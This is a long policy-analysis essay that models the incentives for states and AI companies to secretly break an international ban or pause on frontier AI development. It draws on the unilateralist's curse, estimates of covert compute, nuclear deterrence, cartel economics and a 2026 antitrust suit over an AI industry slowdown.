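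A party that exceeds the limit slightly gets only a slight advantage. To gain a decisive lead, it would have to go far enough past the limit to face the danger it fears. Years ago, leading developers passed the limit of 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues propose, and people could keep the resulting models. A secret project that only reproduced one of those models would run little risk and gain little, because everyone could already use something similar. Governments also sometimes keep promises they would gain by breaking, and small gains are the easiest to forgo. The greater harm from minor cheating may be the suspicion it causes. In the contest example at q = 0.3, a one in nine chance that the other side is racing is enough to end compliance.

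### The least worried party

A ban fails if any capable party breaks it successfully, so the average view of the danger may matter less than the most optimistic one. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Several agents who all want the common good can each take an action that affects everyone, but each judges its value with some error. Whoever overestimates the value most will act, and the largest overestimate is likely to grow with the number of agents.

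In one of the paper's cases, the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors in agents' estimates of that value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

The same thing can happen in the contest example. Suppose the true chance of losing control is 0.4, well above the 0.28 at which cheating stops paying. Each party estimates this chance independently, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and cheats if its estimate is below 0.28. Each party then has an 11% chance of cheating. The chance that at least one cheats is 21% with two parties, 44% with five and 69% with ten. These parties are selfish, unlike those of Bostrom and colleagues, so a smaller underestimate of the danger is enough to make a party cheat if it especially wants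 to win.

The number of capable parties therefore matters. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these programmes could have competed with the leading laboratories. But Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer might catch up in a couple of years. They expect most countries to join once those countries understand the risks, and keep sanctions in reserve for the rest.

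An optimist can correct for its own optimism. Its decision matters only if nobody else has acted, in which case the others have probably judged the action harmful. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when the action's true value is uncertain, each of four agents should act only if its estimate is above 1, instead of above 0. The post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* shows that adding more agents who reason this way does not make it certain that one will wrongly act. In one case, 15 agents each have a private impression that is right 75% of the time. An agent with a favourable impression should then act only about 15% of the time, though mistakes remain common.

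This correction is weaker for a party deciding whether to break a ban. Others' compliance is evidence that they think AI is dangerous, but they may also comply because they fear inspectors or have less to gain. The party could also suspect that some of them are already cheating. A lone dissenter is also sometimes right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour their advice to conform. But a single mistake with superintelligence could be irreversible, so a good average record among dissenters offers little reassurance.

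The curse can also make a violation more dangerous. The party most likely to cheat is the one that worries least about losing control, and it may take fewer precautions. Compliers should therefore expect a secret project to be riskier than the same project run by an average developer.

### Safety research during a ban

Most proposals for a ban are meant to give safety researchers time. If the research succeeds, q falls and cheating becomes more attractive. In the contest example, lowering q from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the incentive to break a fully observed ban from −8 to 6.4.

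Gan's model gives illustrative figures for how fast this might happen. Full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and each year of safety research cuts the later hazard to about 0.36 of its previous level. One year would bring the chance of catastrophe down to about 39%, and two years to about 16%. With these figures, the contest example would change from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma after roughly 17 months. The calculation assumes that a secret project could use everything the safety researchers had learned. A project that had to hide from outside reviewers might apply the lessons badly, which would delay the change.

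Progress on safety also makes compliance more valuable if the parties expect to lift the ban and share a safer technology. Let G be what a party expects to gain from that. Its incentive to defect is then

(1 − q)V − qD − c − G.

At q = 0.1, the party complies if G is above 6.4, a little more than half the value of winning outright. A permanent ban offers no G, so safety research only adds to the temptation to cheat. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow the halt to end after alignment research succeeds, but this gives a party a reason to comply only if it believes the others will agree to end the halt.

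Gan finds that the benefit to compliers can be the larger effect. With illustrative monitoring costs, two countries can sustain a pause for 18.9 months. If both do matching safety research and can verify each other's, the pause lasts 25.5 months, because cooperation is worth more and a secret advance is less attractive. Verification may be difficult, since a country could cheat using a computing centre it has set aside for safety research.

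Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that faster safety research favours restraint. In the earlier example, raising its speed from half to nine-tenths of the top speed of development lowers one hazard threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 and the other from 1 to 0.2. Faster safety research also makes racing safer, but they prove that this does not cancel the effect. The rule in their model lets firms advance as fast as safety does, so when safety research speeds up, a firm that obeys the rule gives up less by not racing. Under a fixed limit, a firm that complied would give up more as the technology became safer.

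A limit that rises with safety still requires the parties to agree on how safe the technology is. Suppose five parties' estimates of q centre on 0.6, again with a standard deviation of 0.1. The chance that any of them puts it below 0.28 is about 0.3%. If research lowers the centre to 0.4, that chance rises to 44%, although the typical party still thinks cheating is not worth the risk. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* shows that a majority vote would make far fewer mistakes than separate decisions. The parties to a ban could vote on when to raise the limit, but a covert defector could still act before the result.

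## Would a lone secret project gain a decisive lead?

The contest example assumed that a party racing alone always finishes and collects the prize. A real covert project would have only a small part of the world's computing power, and it might take so long that the ban ended or inspectors found it first. If it did build superior AI, its owner would still have to turn that into power over other states, some of them nuclear-armed. How hard both steps are depends on what everyone else still has under the ban.

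### A hidden project among legal ones

Plan A lets monitored AI development continue under a rising ceiling. It models a Chinese covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost roughly $16 billion at 2025 prices. In its scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the hidden chips make up 0.25% of the total. Legal researchers use about half of the world's stock for AI research and development, which gives them about 200 times as much computing power as the covert project.

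A larger stock might escape the inspectors. A reader commenting on a list of open research questions about the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* quotes the plan's supporting analysis, which estimates that a competent Chinese effort could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI chips out of the agreement without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation. The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before adjusting for the chance of discovery. According to the list, members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

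Stocks of this size already exist outside official records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The central estimate is equal to about 3% of the world's stock at the time. Many dealers sold these chips, and selling them is legal in China, so the estimate shows how large an unrecorded stock can be but doesn't show that anyone has gathered one in a single secret project.

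### How much a shortage of chips slows a project down

A developer uses chips to run experiments, run AI systems that do research, and train its final models. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a technical post that uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, estimates that having a tenth as many chips for all three would make progress towards superintelligence about six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8.

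The slowdown is less than tenfold because research does not slow as much as training does. Let r be the factor by which research effort falls, and let β measure how quickly further improvements in software become harder to find. The post's assumptions then give a slowdown of

N = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β)).

For example, if effort falls by a factor of 3.6 and β is 1, N is the square root of 36, or 6. If improvements never get harder to find, β is 0 and the slowdown is r. If they get harder very quickly, better software can hardly make up for missing chips, and the slowdown approaches 10.

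A rough extension of this estimate shows why Plan A predicts that a hidden project would take so long. Suppose that a leading company would have had 20 million H100-equivalents without the agreement, 40 times as many as the covert project. If every tenfold cut slows progress sixfold, a fortyfold cut slows it about eighteenfold. Work that would have taken the company a year would take the covert project about 18 years. The ends of the 80% interval give 7 and 28 years. According to Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculated that a state that had hidden 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade.

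The model favors small projects in one way by assuming that a developer can keep improving the same AI without ever starting over. But the result also depends on how far the project has to go. A commenter on the post used a similar model to study military strikes that destroyed 90% of the leading laboratory's present and future computing power and damaged the chip supply. In that model, an early strike delayed superintelligence by about 7.5 years, while one shortly before the end of training delayed it by six months. A ban that freezes AI just short of superintelligence therefore leaves a covert project much less to do than one that freezes it earlier.

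In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that anyone who believes a covert project could reach superintelligence in two years with so few chips should also believe that the largest legal projects could get there in a few months. By this reasoning, people who fear small hidden projects should fear the present race even more.

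The comparison is less comforting under a ban, which forbids the legal projects to use that speed. Their speed helps only if they can move ahead when they need to. Kokotajlo counts this as an advantage of Plan A, under which governments can adjust the pace of the monitored projects to keep them ahead of any hidden one. The monitored projects could not simply go as fast as possible, because a covert project would probably take much of its progress from them.

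### When everyone else has stopped

A stricter ban could remove most AI chips from the world. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, a post from April 2026, proposes getting rid of both the advanced chips and the factories that make them. One reader of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that contains Plan A, asked why the governments in it did not do this. Like Scher and colleagues, the reader thought rebuilding the industry would take at least a decade.

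A participant writing as a member of the Plan A team replied that dismantling the industry might be as good as Plan A or better, but could make cheating more valuable. A covert project with 100,000 chips would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A and might bring a lot under a shutdown. In the participant's example, talks about restarting AI are still deadlocked in 2040, and the covert project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient. It is a few years away from automating AI research and would probably have superintelligence a few years after that. The participant added that the team had modelled hidden projects and that it was not obvious which way the comparison would go.

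Kokotajlo makes much the same comparison in the 80,000 Hours interview. He says that if a large covert project exists and nobody else is making progress, people should be at least somewhat concerned that it will eventually build "something crazy".

The MIRI draft halts frontier development but keeps the chips, which places it between Plan A and a world without AI chips. Under it, a covert project could have more chips doing forbidden work than anyone else, but compliers would still own far more chips in total and could start using them again if they found the project. If compliers had destroyed their chips, the covert project's 100,000 chips might be the largest collection anywhere.

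| | Plan A | Halt that keeps the chips | Halt that removes the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal work at the frontier | Continues under a ceiling | Stops | Stops |
| Chips in compliers' hands | About 200 million in 2029, then more | Most of the existing stock | Very few |
| New public research to copy | Nearly all of it | Very little | Very little |
| What compliers need to catch up | A higher ceiling | New training runs | New factories |

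### What a lone project loses

Under a shutdown that also stopped research, a covert defector would have no new research from others to copy. By contrast, Plan A requires developers to publish their research, so nearly every new idea also reaches any hidden project. The plan's discussion of further work explains that algorithms spread to covert projects while chips do not, which is why the AI Futures Project wants most legal progress to come from adding chips. In *AI 2040*, a company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job from small amounts of data, a discovery that would be "a huge gift" to any covert projects.

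The loss could be very large. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that algorithms have been improving about 3.5-fold a year, slightly faster than the threefold rate Scher and colleagues cite. Ten years at that rate would make algorithms about 280,000 times more efficient. The lone project in the exchange achieved a 10- to 100-fold improvement in about the same time, or 1.3- to 1.6-fold a year.

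That difference comes partly from the missing research and partly from the field's fast-growing supply of chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses a model in which halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth in the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In that model, a covert project that could not add to its chips would slow down sharply. In the model behind the sixfold estimate, the project would fare better, because software keeps improving with a fixed number of chips, though more and more slowly unless research effort rises.

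The project's existing chips would also wear out. The reader who favoured dismantling the industry thought that most AI chips break after about five years of use, and a shutdown would leave few places to buy new ones. If half the chips failed every five years, 100,000 would shrink to 25,000 in a decade, and a 100-fold improvement in algorithms would yield a 25-fold gain overall. If four in five failed every five years, only 4,000 would be left. The same improvement would then yield a fourfold gain, and a tenfold improvement would leave the project worse off than when it started.

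A small staff is probably a lesser handicap. In the AI Futures Project's model, experiments limit the speed of research much more than labour does, and AI takes over the labour as it improves. Until then, a shortage of researchers would slow the project more, especially if nobody outside could check its results. But the MIRI draft lets people keep existing models, which could do some of the missing researchers' work.

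### What it gains from the others' restraint

Once its rivals have stopped work under a shutdown, a covert project will pass them at any rate of progress, provided that it has enough time and keeps enough chips running. If the rivals were still working and their algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year, a project whose algorithms improved 1.5-fold would fall further behind every year. Kokotajlo says that a small hidden stock of chips poses little threat within a couple of years but could do "all sorts of things" over decades. The risk from small projects is therefore greatest under the longest bans.

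A breakthrough that needed few chips would shorten the wait. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's list of open questions assumed that running a human brain takes about 10¹⁵ operations per second (one petaFLOP per second), roughly what one H100 supplies. By that measure, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could run more than a million human-level minds if someone found algorithms as efficient as the brain's. The hardware might therefore be enough, but this calculation isn't evidence that anyone is close to finding those algorithms.

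A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* points out that sudden improvements that need far less than frontier computing power have been rare. The writer would worry more if there were reason to think that much more effort would go into finding them under Plan A. History may be a weaker guide to a long shutdown, because the largest developers have always been able to add chips, whereas a covert team that could not would have every reason to look for methods that work without more chips.

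Readers of the scenario also disagree about how much small-scale research can achieve. One thinks a community free to share its ideas will probably discover an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another attributes about 90% of algorithmic progress to methods that depend on large amounts of computing. If the first reader is right, a ban on chips alone would stop almost no one, and a lone defector would soon be one of several. If the second is right, a covert project could spend years refining methods that matter only at a scale it cannot reach.

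### From better AI to dominance

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives arguments for and against the view that a project with better AI than anyone else's would have a decisive lead. The main argument in favour is that a small lead can grow very quickly once AI automates AI research, because both chips and algorithms could still improve many times over. The leader could then interfere with its rivals' AI projects while it built up an economic and finally a military advantage. Delaney considers it about 70% likely that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence, though that expectation could be wrong.

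But as Delaney notes, dominance depends on the gap between the two sides rather than on a fixed level of capability, and a rival whose AI is nearly as good is unlikely to lose its power. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month gap would not let anyone take over the world unless AI was improving explosively. The shortage of chips that delayed a covert project's AI would also slow its improvement.

The shortage would also limit how much the owner could do with better AI. Delaney observes that China might be unable to compete with the United States even with the same models, because it has fewer chips to run them on. The covert project in Plan A would face 400 times its own computing power, much of it running AI that was only somewhat less capable, so its AI would have to be good enough to make up for that disadvantage. A covert project would not face this opposition in a shutdown that had removed the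 chips.

The lead also has to last long enough for the project to build something with it. The reader who wanted to dismantle the chip industry argued that superior AI would not be catastrophic unless it could produce invincible weapons in a basement. In this view, if it had to build robots, then better robots, and finally chip factories and armies of drones, other states would notice and bomb them. In a world that had given up advanced computing, this construction would start from very little and stand out.

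The reader added that Plan A would give a covert winner much more to work with. By the mid-2030s the scenario has huge data centres, an economy full of robots and large numbers of military drones. A secretly built AI could try to take control of some of these instead of starting from nothing. Wide access to AI therefore makes a decisive lead harder to win but possibly easier to use, and a shutdown does the reverse. A government choosing between the two policies has to judge whether a secret project is more likely to fail at the research or at building the physical capacity to use its results.

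### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to doubt that better AI would be decisive, because a lead is not decisive in the sense used here if a rival can still destroy the leader's cities. Delaney argues that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable a rival's arsenal before the rival realised what was happening. States can protect their missile control systems from cyberattack by keeping them disconnected from outside networks. An attempt to disable every missile physically would probably miss some, leaving dozens of warheads ready for retaliation.

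AI might still weaken deterrence by speeding up other technologies. OpenAI's *International security* describes a hypothetical world in which, by 2030, AI has made undersea sensing advance ten times faster, so that by 2040 the field has made a century's progress at the old pace. Nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines so that no first strike can destroy them all, and much better sensors would threaten that protection. But an attacker would have to spread those sensors through the oceans and learn to trust them with its own survival. Rivals would have time to discover the sensors and respond, unless they lacked comparable technology.

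A state with a decisive lead might not use it to conquer anyone. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes failure very unlikely, from an overwhelming one, which also lets the state succeed with almost no sacrifice. With only a decisive advantage, the United States could still lose trade and divert resources from rapid growth at home if it confronted China, and any surviving Chinese missiles would put American cities at risk. The owner of a secret superintelligence might therefore prefer to use its lead to bargain, which would make T smaller than the value of world domination. T could still be well above R, since a state can benefit from a large lead without ruling the others.

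### Using a secret advantage

To coerce a rival, a state has to reveal what it can do, which ends the secrecy that kept the complying states idle. A covert defector could wait until it was sure of winning, but meanwhile its AI would bring it little international influence and inspectors might discover the project.

A defector could quietly use its AI to analyse intelligence or design weapons, for example. This would not force a rival to give anything up, but it might prepare the way for a sudden move later. The AI Futures Project leaves open whether the United States and China should agree to limit weapons designed by advanced AI. A defector might gain a military advantage by secretly developing weapons that the agreement limits, but without a limit the two countries might start an arms race that could destroy the planet.

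Compliers that still have advanced AI can prepare for an attack by a weapon they have not seen. Under Plan A, governments spend heavily on defence against threats such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and they have AI nearly as capable as the defector's to help them. States that had shut down their AI could also prepare, but they would have no way to study the defector's abilities.

### What these doubts do to the payoff

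The contest example can include both doubts about a lone project. Let f be the chance that it finishes while everyone else complies, and let d be the chance that its lead proves decisive, provided that its owner keeps control of the AI. The incentive to break a fully observed ban is then

f[(1 − q)dV − qD] − c.

The table uses V = 12, D = 24 and c = 2, as before, with a 10% chance of losing control (q = 0.1).

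| Chance of finishing (f) | Incentive if the lead is always decisive | Incentive if the lead is decisive half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | −1.16 | −1.7 |

Plan A puts a covert project's chance of victory below 10%, which corresponds to the bottom row or worse. With these numbers, a party would not gain by cheating on Plan A. In a long shutdown, f might be much higher. If f were one half, a party would gain by cheating whenever it thought the lead had at least a 60% chance of being decisive.

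The result depends heavily on the cost of trying, c. A great power could easily afford $16 billion, so c may be well below 2. At c = 0.5, even a one in ten chance of finishing would make cheating worth 0.34, if the lead were certain to be decisive and nobody punished the attempt.

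## How does cheating on an AI ban compare with cheating in a cartel?

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to produce less, or to charge more, than they would if they competed. Each member could earn still more by secretly breaking the agreement while the others kept to it, and a party to an AI ban would face the same temptation. Many cartels have left records, so economists can check their theories of cheating against what firms did.

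### Ten firms with quotas

Suppose ten identical firms sell the same product. The price is a − Q, where Q is their total output, and every unit costs the same to make. If we choose the units of measurement so that a exceeds this cost by 1, the firms earn a margin of 1 − Q on each unit sold. Economists call this a Cournot model, after Augustin Cournot, who described it in 1838.

Total profit is Q(1 − Q), which is highest when Q is 0.5. If the ten firms share that output equally, each produces 0.05, earns a margin of 0.5 per unit, and makes a profit of 0.025. This is R, the payoff when everyone complies.

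If one firm cheats while the other nine produce 0.45 between them, the cheater earns x(0.55 − x) by producing x. Its best output is 0.275, more than five times its quota, which earns it T = 0.0756, about three times R. The extra output cuts every firm's margin from 0.5 to 0.275, but the compliers bear most of that loss. Each complier's profit drops from 0.025 to 0.0138, and together they lose twice as much as the cheater gains. If all ten firms compete openly, each produces 1/11 and earns P = 0.0083.

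The table shows what happens between these extremes. Firms that ignore their quotas choose whatever output earns them most, given what the others produce.

| Other firms keeping their quotas | Payoff to defection | Payoff to complying | Incentive to defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0083 | 0.0048 | 0.0035 |
| 3 | 0.0113 | 0.0057 | 0.0056 |
| 5 | 0.0156 | 0.0070 | 0.0086 |
| 7 | 0.0264 | 0.0100 | 0.0164 |
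| 9 | 0.0756 | 0.0250 | 0.0506 |

From top to bottom, the payoff to defection rises about ninefold and the incentive to defect about fourteenfold. In the four-party AI contest, the incentive could level off or fall when the last rival complied, because complying then carried no risk of defeat. Cartel members face no such defeat. A complier benefits from the others' restraint only on its small quota, while a cheat benefits on everything it sells. Wide compliance making cheating more attractive is therefore clearer in a cartel than in an AI race.

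### Why members comply anyway

Firms in a cartel deal with each other again and again. Suppose that the others respond to any violation by competing openly for ever. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value a firm puts today on 1 of profit in the next period. A complier earns R in every period, while a cheat earns T once and P from then on. Complying pays if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With n firms, R is 1/(4n), T is (n + 1)²/(16n²) and P is 1/(n + 1)², so the condition becomes

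δ ≥ (n + 1)²/(n² + 6n + 1).

The right-hand side is 0.53 for two firms, 0.75 for ten and 0.96 for a hundred. Members of a large cartel have to be more patient because each has a smaller share of the cartel's profit to lose.

For three or more firms, the condition is stricter if they compete by setting prices. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) uses a version in which a cheat slightly undercuts the others, takes the whole market for one period and then earns nothing. Complying then pays if δ is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.9 for ten. This version is closer to an AI race because the cheat takes everything.

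A period here is the time the others take to respond, so quick detection can make up for impatience. If firms discount future profit by 10% a year, the ten-firm Cournot cartel holds if the others respond within about 2.9 years, and the price-setting cartel holds if they respond within about one year. But both results assume that the others can still punish the cheater, and a decisive lead in AI would prevent that.

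### Telling cheating from bad luck

In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) treated policing a cartel as an information problem. Members agree on a price, but any of them can secretly offer discounts. The others match the discount once they find out, so cheating pays only while it stays hidden.

Secret discounts tend to leak, and the risk grows with the number of customers who receive them. If a rival has a 1% chance of learning of each discount, a firm that gives discounts to 100 customers has a 63% chance of exposure, and with 1,000 customers exposure is almost certain. Stigler therefore predicted that cartels would keep to their agreed prices better when selling to many small buyers than to a few large ones. A covert AI project also becomes harder to hide as more people learn of it, but a government can choose its staff for discretion, which a price-cutter cannot do with its customers.

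If nobody reveals the cheating, firms have to infer it from their own sales, and some customers switch suppliers for ordinary reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this problem to a dice game. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20 may just be unlucky, but one who loses 400 out of 1,000 at the same odds should conclude that the die is unfair. The first result is about 1.5 standard deviations from what the player expected and the second is about 7, so firms will detect cheating that continues for long enough.

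Stigler calculated how much business a cheat could take before its rivals became suspicious. One of his cases has 100 buyers, each with a 90% chance of returning to its usual supplier. With only two sellers, a cheat can add 4.2% to its sales without arousing suspicion. With ten, it can add 5.4% at the expense of each rival, or about 50% in all. The total gain grows roughly in line with the number of rivals, because each one's loss is small enough to look like chance. If the nine rivals pool their figures, the cheat can gain only about 29%, though Stigler warned that one member of the pool might itself be cheating.

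Stigler thought the most efficient remedy was to fix each firm's market share, inspect its output, and make firms that exceeded their share compensate the rest. This removes the reason to cut prices secretly. A cartel that detects cheating slowly has to set its price only a little above the competitive level, so that firms gain less by cheating. The equivalent for an AI ban is a looser limit.

### Price wars without a cheat

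Punishment is harder to manage when the evidence is ambiguous. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that see only the market price, which falls both when someone overproduces and when demand is weak. The firms agree that whenever the price drops below a trigger level, they will all compete openly for a fixed time and then return to their quotas. A firm that overproduced would earn more immediately but would make this punishment more likely. In equilibrium the two effects balance, so no firm cheats.

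Price wars still break out, because weak demand sometimes lowers prices. The firms can work out that nobody cheated, since they know that cheating would not have paid. But they have to start a price war anyway, because cheating would pay if low prices didn't trigger one.

Green and Porter thought that American rail freight in the 1880s fitted their model well. The railways' cartel, the Joint Executive Committee, set rates for freight between Chicago and the Atlantic coast. If a price war had a 2.5% chance of starting in any normal week and lasted ten weeks, which is close to Porter's estimates for this cartel, firms would spend about a fifth of their time in price wars. If the ten-firm Cournot cartel spent that much time in them, its average profit would fall by about 13%.

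The railway evidence can also be interpreted differently. Levenstein and Suslow count three cartel episodes among the Midwestern railways from 1879, lasting 1.7 years on average. They also cite the economist Paul MacAvoy, who argued in 1965 that the railway cartels kept breaking down because members could not prevent cheating. In Green and Porter's account, the price wars kept the cartel together, but they claim only "presumptive evidence" for this view.

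Compliers with an AI ban could not safely use the trigger rule. If they resumed development whenever the evidence suggested cheating, they would sometimes race when nobody had cheated. Firms can return to the old price after a price war, but states that had raced for ten weeks would keep the new models and whatever their researchers had learned, and the next race would start from there. Compliers would need a less drastic first response to suspicion, such as a special inspection.

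### Staying outside

A firm can also refuse to join a cartel, as a state can refuse to sign a treaty. If k of the ten Cournot firms form a cartel and choose their joint output as if they were one firm, while each outsider chooses its own, then each outsider earns 1/(12 − k)² and the cartel's members split that same amount among themselves.

| Members of the cartel (k) | Profit of each outsider | Profit of each member |
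|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0204 | 0.0041 |
| 8 | 0.0625 | 0.0078 |
| 9 | 0.1111 | 0.0123 |
| 10 | – | 0.0250 |

Outsiders gain as the cartel grows. The last firm outside earns nine times as much as each of the nine members. It also earns more than a member that cheated secretly would (0.1111 against 0.0756), because the nine members know it is outside and cut their combined output from 0.45 to 0.33 to support the price.

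Claude d'Aspremont and three co-authors studied this problem in 1983, in a model where a cartel sets the price and smaller outsiders accept it. Outsiders always earn more than members, but some size of cartel is stable because a member that left would lower the price so much that it would not gain by leaving. In 1994, the economist Scott Barrett applied similar reasoning to environmental treaties and concluded that a treaty nobody enforces from outside can keep many members only if it achieves little more than the countries would achieve without it.

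Havell's thesis on cartel membership finds that small firms in large cartels are the most likely to join or leave. Cartels whose membership changed more often were less likely to break down in any given period, so a cartel can survive some departures.

When a member openly leaves a cartel, the remaining members cut production to accommodate it, so leaving openly is more profitable than cheating secretly. Under an AI ban, cheating secretly is probably better for the defector, because compliers would respond to an open exit by racing or imposing sanctions.

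### How long real cartels last

Cartels often last for years even though their members are tempted to cheat. Levenstein and Suslow's review of earlier research found average lifetimes between 3.7 and 10 years in studies that covered many cartels at once. In 19 detailed case studies covering 50 episodes of collusion, the median was about six years. Individual cartels lasted anywhere from less than a year to decades.

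Cheating was the main cause of collapse in only three of the 50 episodes. New competitors ended just over a third, and disputes about how to divide the market or adjust the agreement ended about a quarter. The broader studies attribute between 24% and 59% of breakdowns to cheating or disagreement, without separating the two.

Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average. Antitrust action ended almost 80% of them, and cheating was the main reason six ended. Many of the others continued even though some of their members cheated.

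The sample leaves out cartels that nobody caught, and it probably misses many that fell apart within months. The sample is therefore better evidence that established cartels can survive cheating than that firms seldom cheat.

The surviving cartels also worked hard to prevent violations. Four-fifths exchanged figures on sales, production or prices, and some hired an outside company to collect them. One-third had a scheme for compensating members whose sales fell short. In the vitamin A cartel, a firm that had sold well over its quota by the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the others. Cartels with such schemes were less likely to break up on their own, while those that retaliated against members were more likely to, perhaps because they were already in trouble when they retaliated.

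A cartel was also more likely to collapse when one of its members earned too little to cover its interest payments, which fits the theory that impatient firms cheat. Ordinary changes in market interest rates had no clear effect. The comparable danger for an AI ban is a government that expects to lose a war or fall from power, and so has little reason to care what happens to the agreement later.

The cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's sample ranged from two firms to 35, and the number of members made no measurable difference, although theory predicts that large cartels are harder to hold together. Laboratory experiments support the theory. In a 2004 paper, Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler examined Cournot markets with two to five sellers and found some collusion with two sellers and none with four or five. The participants could not negotiate, whereas members of every cartel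 in the sample met face to face, and many of the larger cartels had help from a trade association. The number of members may matter less once they have a working organisation. Large cartels that never built one would also be unlikely to appear in the sample.

New competitors can undermine a cartel from outside. Chinese producers outside the vitamin B6 cartel raised their share of the world market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel's members abandoned the agreement the following year. An AI ban that bound only today's leading developers could fail in the same way, even if none of them cheated.

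### Where the comparison fails

A cartel can tolerate some cheating because each violation does limited damage. In the ten-firm example, a firm that complies while one other cheats loses less than half its profit until the cartel responds, and it can then compete or renegotiate. If a covert AI project succeeded, the compliers might have no chance to respond. A long record of surviving frequent small violations is therefore much less reassuring for a ban, which one successful violation could end, than for a cartel.

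Cheating in a cartel leaves a trace in the market. Stigler pointed out that a secret discount is worth giving only if it wins business, and rivals can look for signs of cheating in the sales they lose. A covert AI project need not sell anything before it is finished, so its rivals have no lost sales to analyse in the meantime. They have to look for what the project uses, such as chips, electricity and skilled staff.

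This difference has a drawback for a developer that cheats on the ban. A cartel member that secretly cuts its price earns extra profit from the first sale and can stop whenever it likes. The developer has to pay for years of work before it gains anything decisive, and it may lose the whole investment if inspectors find the project halfway through. Inspectors therefore have years to catch a single project, whereas a cartel has a brief chance to notice each of many secret sales.

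Compliers may also differ from cartel members in their ability to punish cheating. Levenstein and Suslow note that spare capacity makes a cartel's threats credible, because firms with idle factories can flood the market as soon as someone cheats. Idle AI chips would make compliers' threats credible in the same way if the halt let them keep the chips. Compliers that had dismantled their chips would need another threat, such as sanctions or force.

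However, the law makes an AI ban easier to enforce than a cartel agreement. Most cartels have to hide from the authorities, so they cannot hire inspectors openly or sue a member that breaks its promise. Stigler observed that American antitrust law rules out some of the most efficient ways of enforcing a price agreement, because prosecutors can detect them so easily. Governments that agreed to an AI ban could send in inspectors, pass laws and punish their own firms in court. AI companies that agreed among themselves to slow down would have none of these powers, and might be breaking the law.

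### The lawsuit over the AI slowdown

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The plaintiffs say this would make subscriptions worth less, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the United States.

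The complaint focuses on 12 September, when Dario Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown and the heads of the other three laboratories publicly agreed. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, it also traces the coordination back to July, when senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement in which they mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort. The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding together that progress should be slower than competition would make it, but not to a company slowing down on its own.

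The plaintiffs treat the companies as a cartel that has agreed to restrict its output, in this case the pace of improvement, at its customers' expense. But a price-fixing cartel restricts something its customers want and could safely have, whereas the companies' stated reason for slowing down is to prevent harm to everyone, including their subscribers. The public statements also set no quotas and provided for no inspections, so this would be an unusually loose cartel.

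Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that companies could start without waiting for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The plaintiffs accept that companies may ask for an exemption or regulation, but Fortune reports that President Trump has rejected calls to regulate.

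The legal risk could make secret cheating on a voluntary slowdown easier. To check on each other, the companies would have to share details of their training runs and computing power, which a court might treat as evidence of a conspiracy. Ordinary cartels face a similar tradeoff. In Levenstein and Suslow's sample, an active trade association made a cartel less likely to collapse on its own but more likely to end in prosecution. Companies that avoid the legal risk by keeping their promises vague give their rivals little to check. Under a legal ban, inspectors could collect the training and computing details without any agreement among the companies.

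## What does disarmament theory say about a few hidden weapons?

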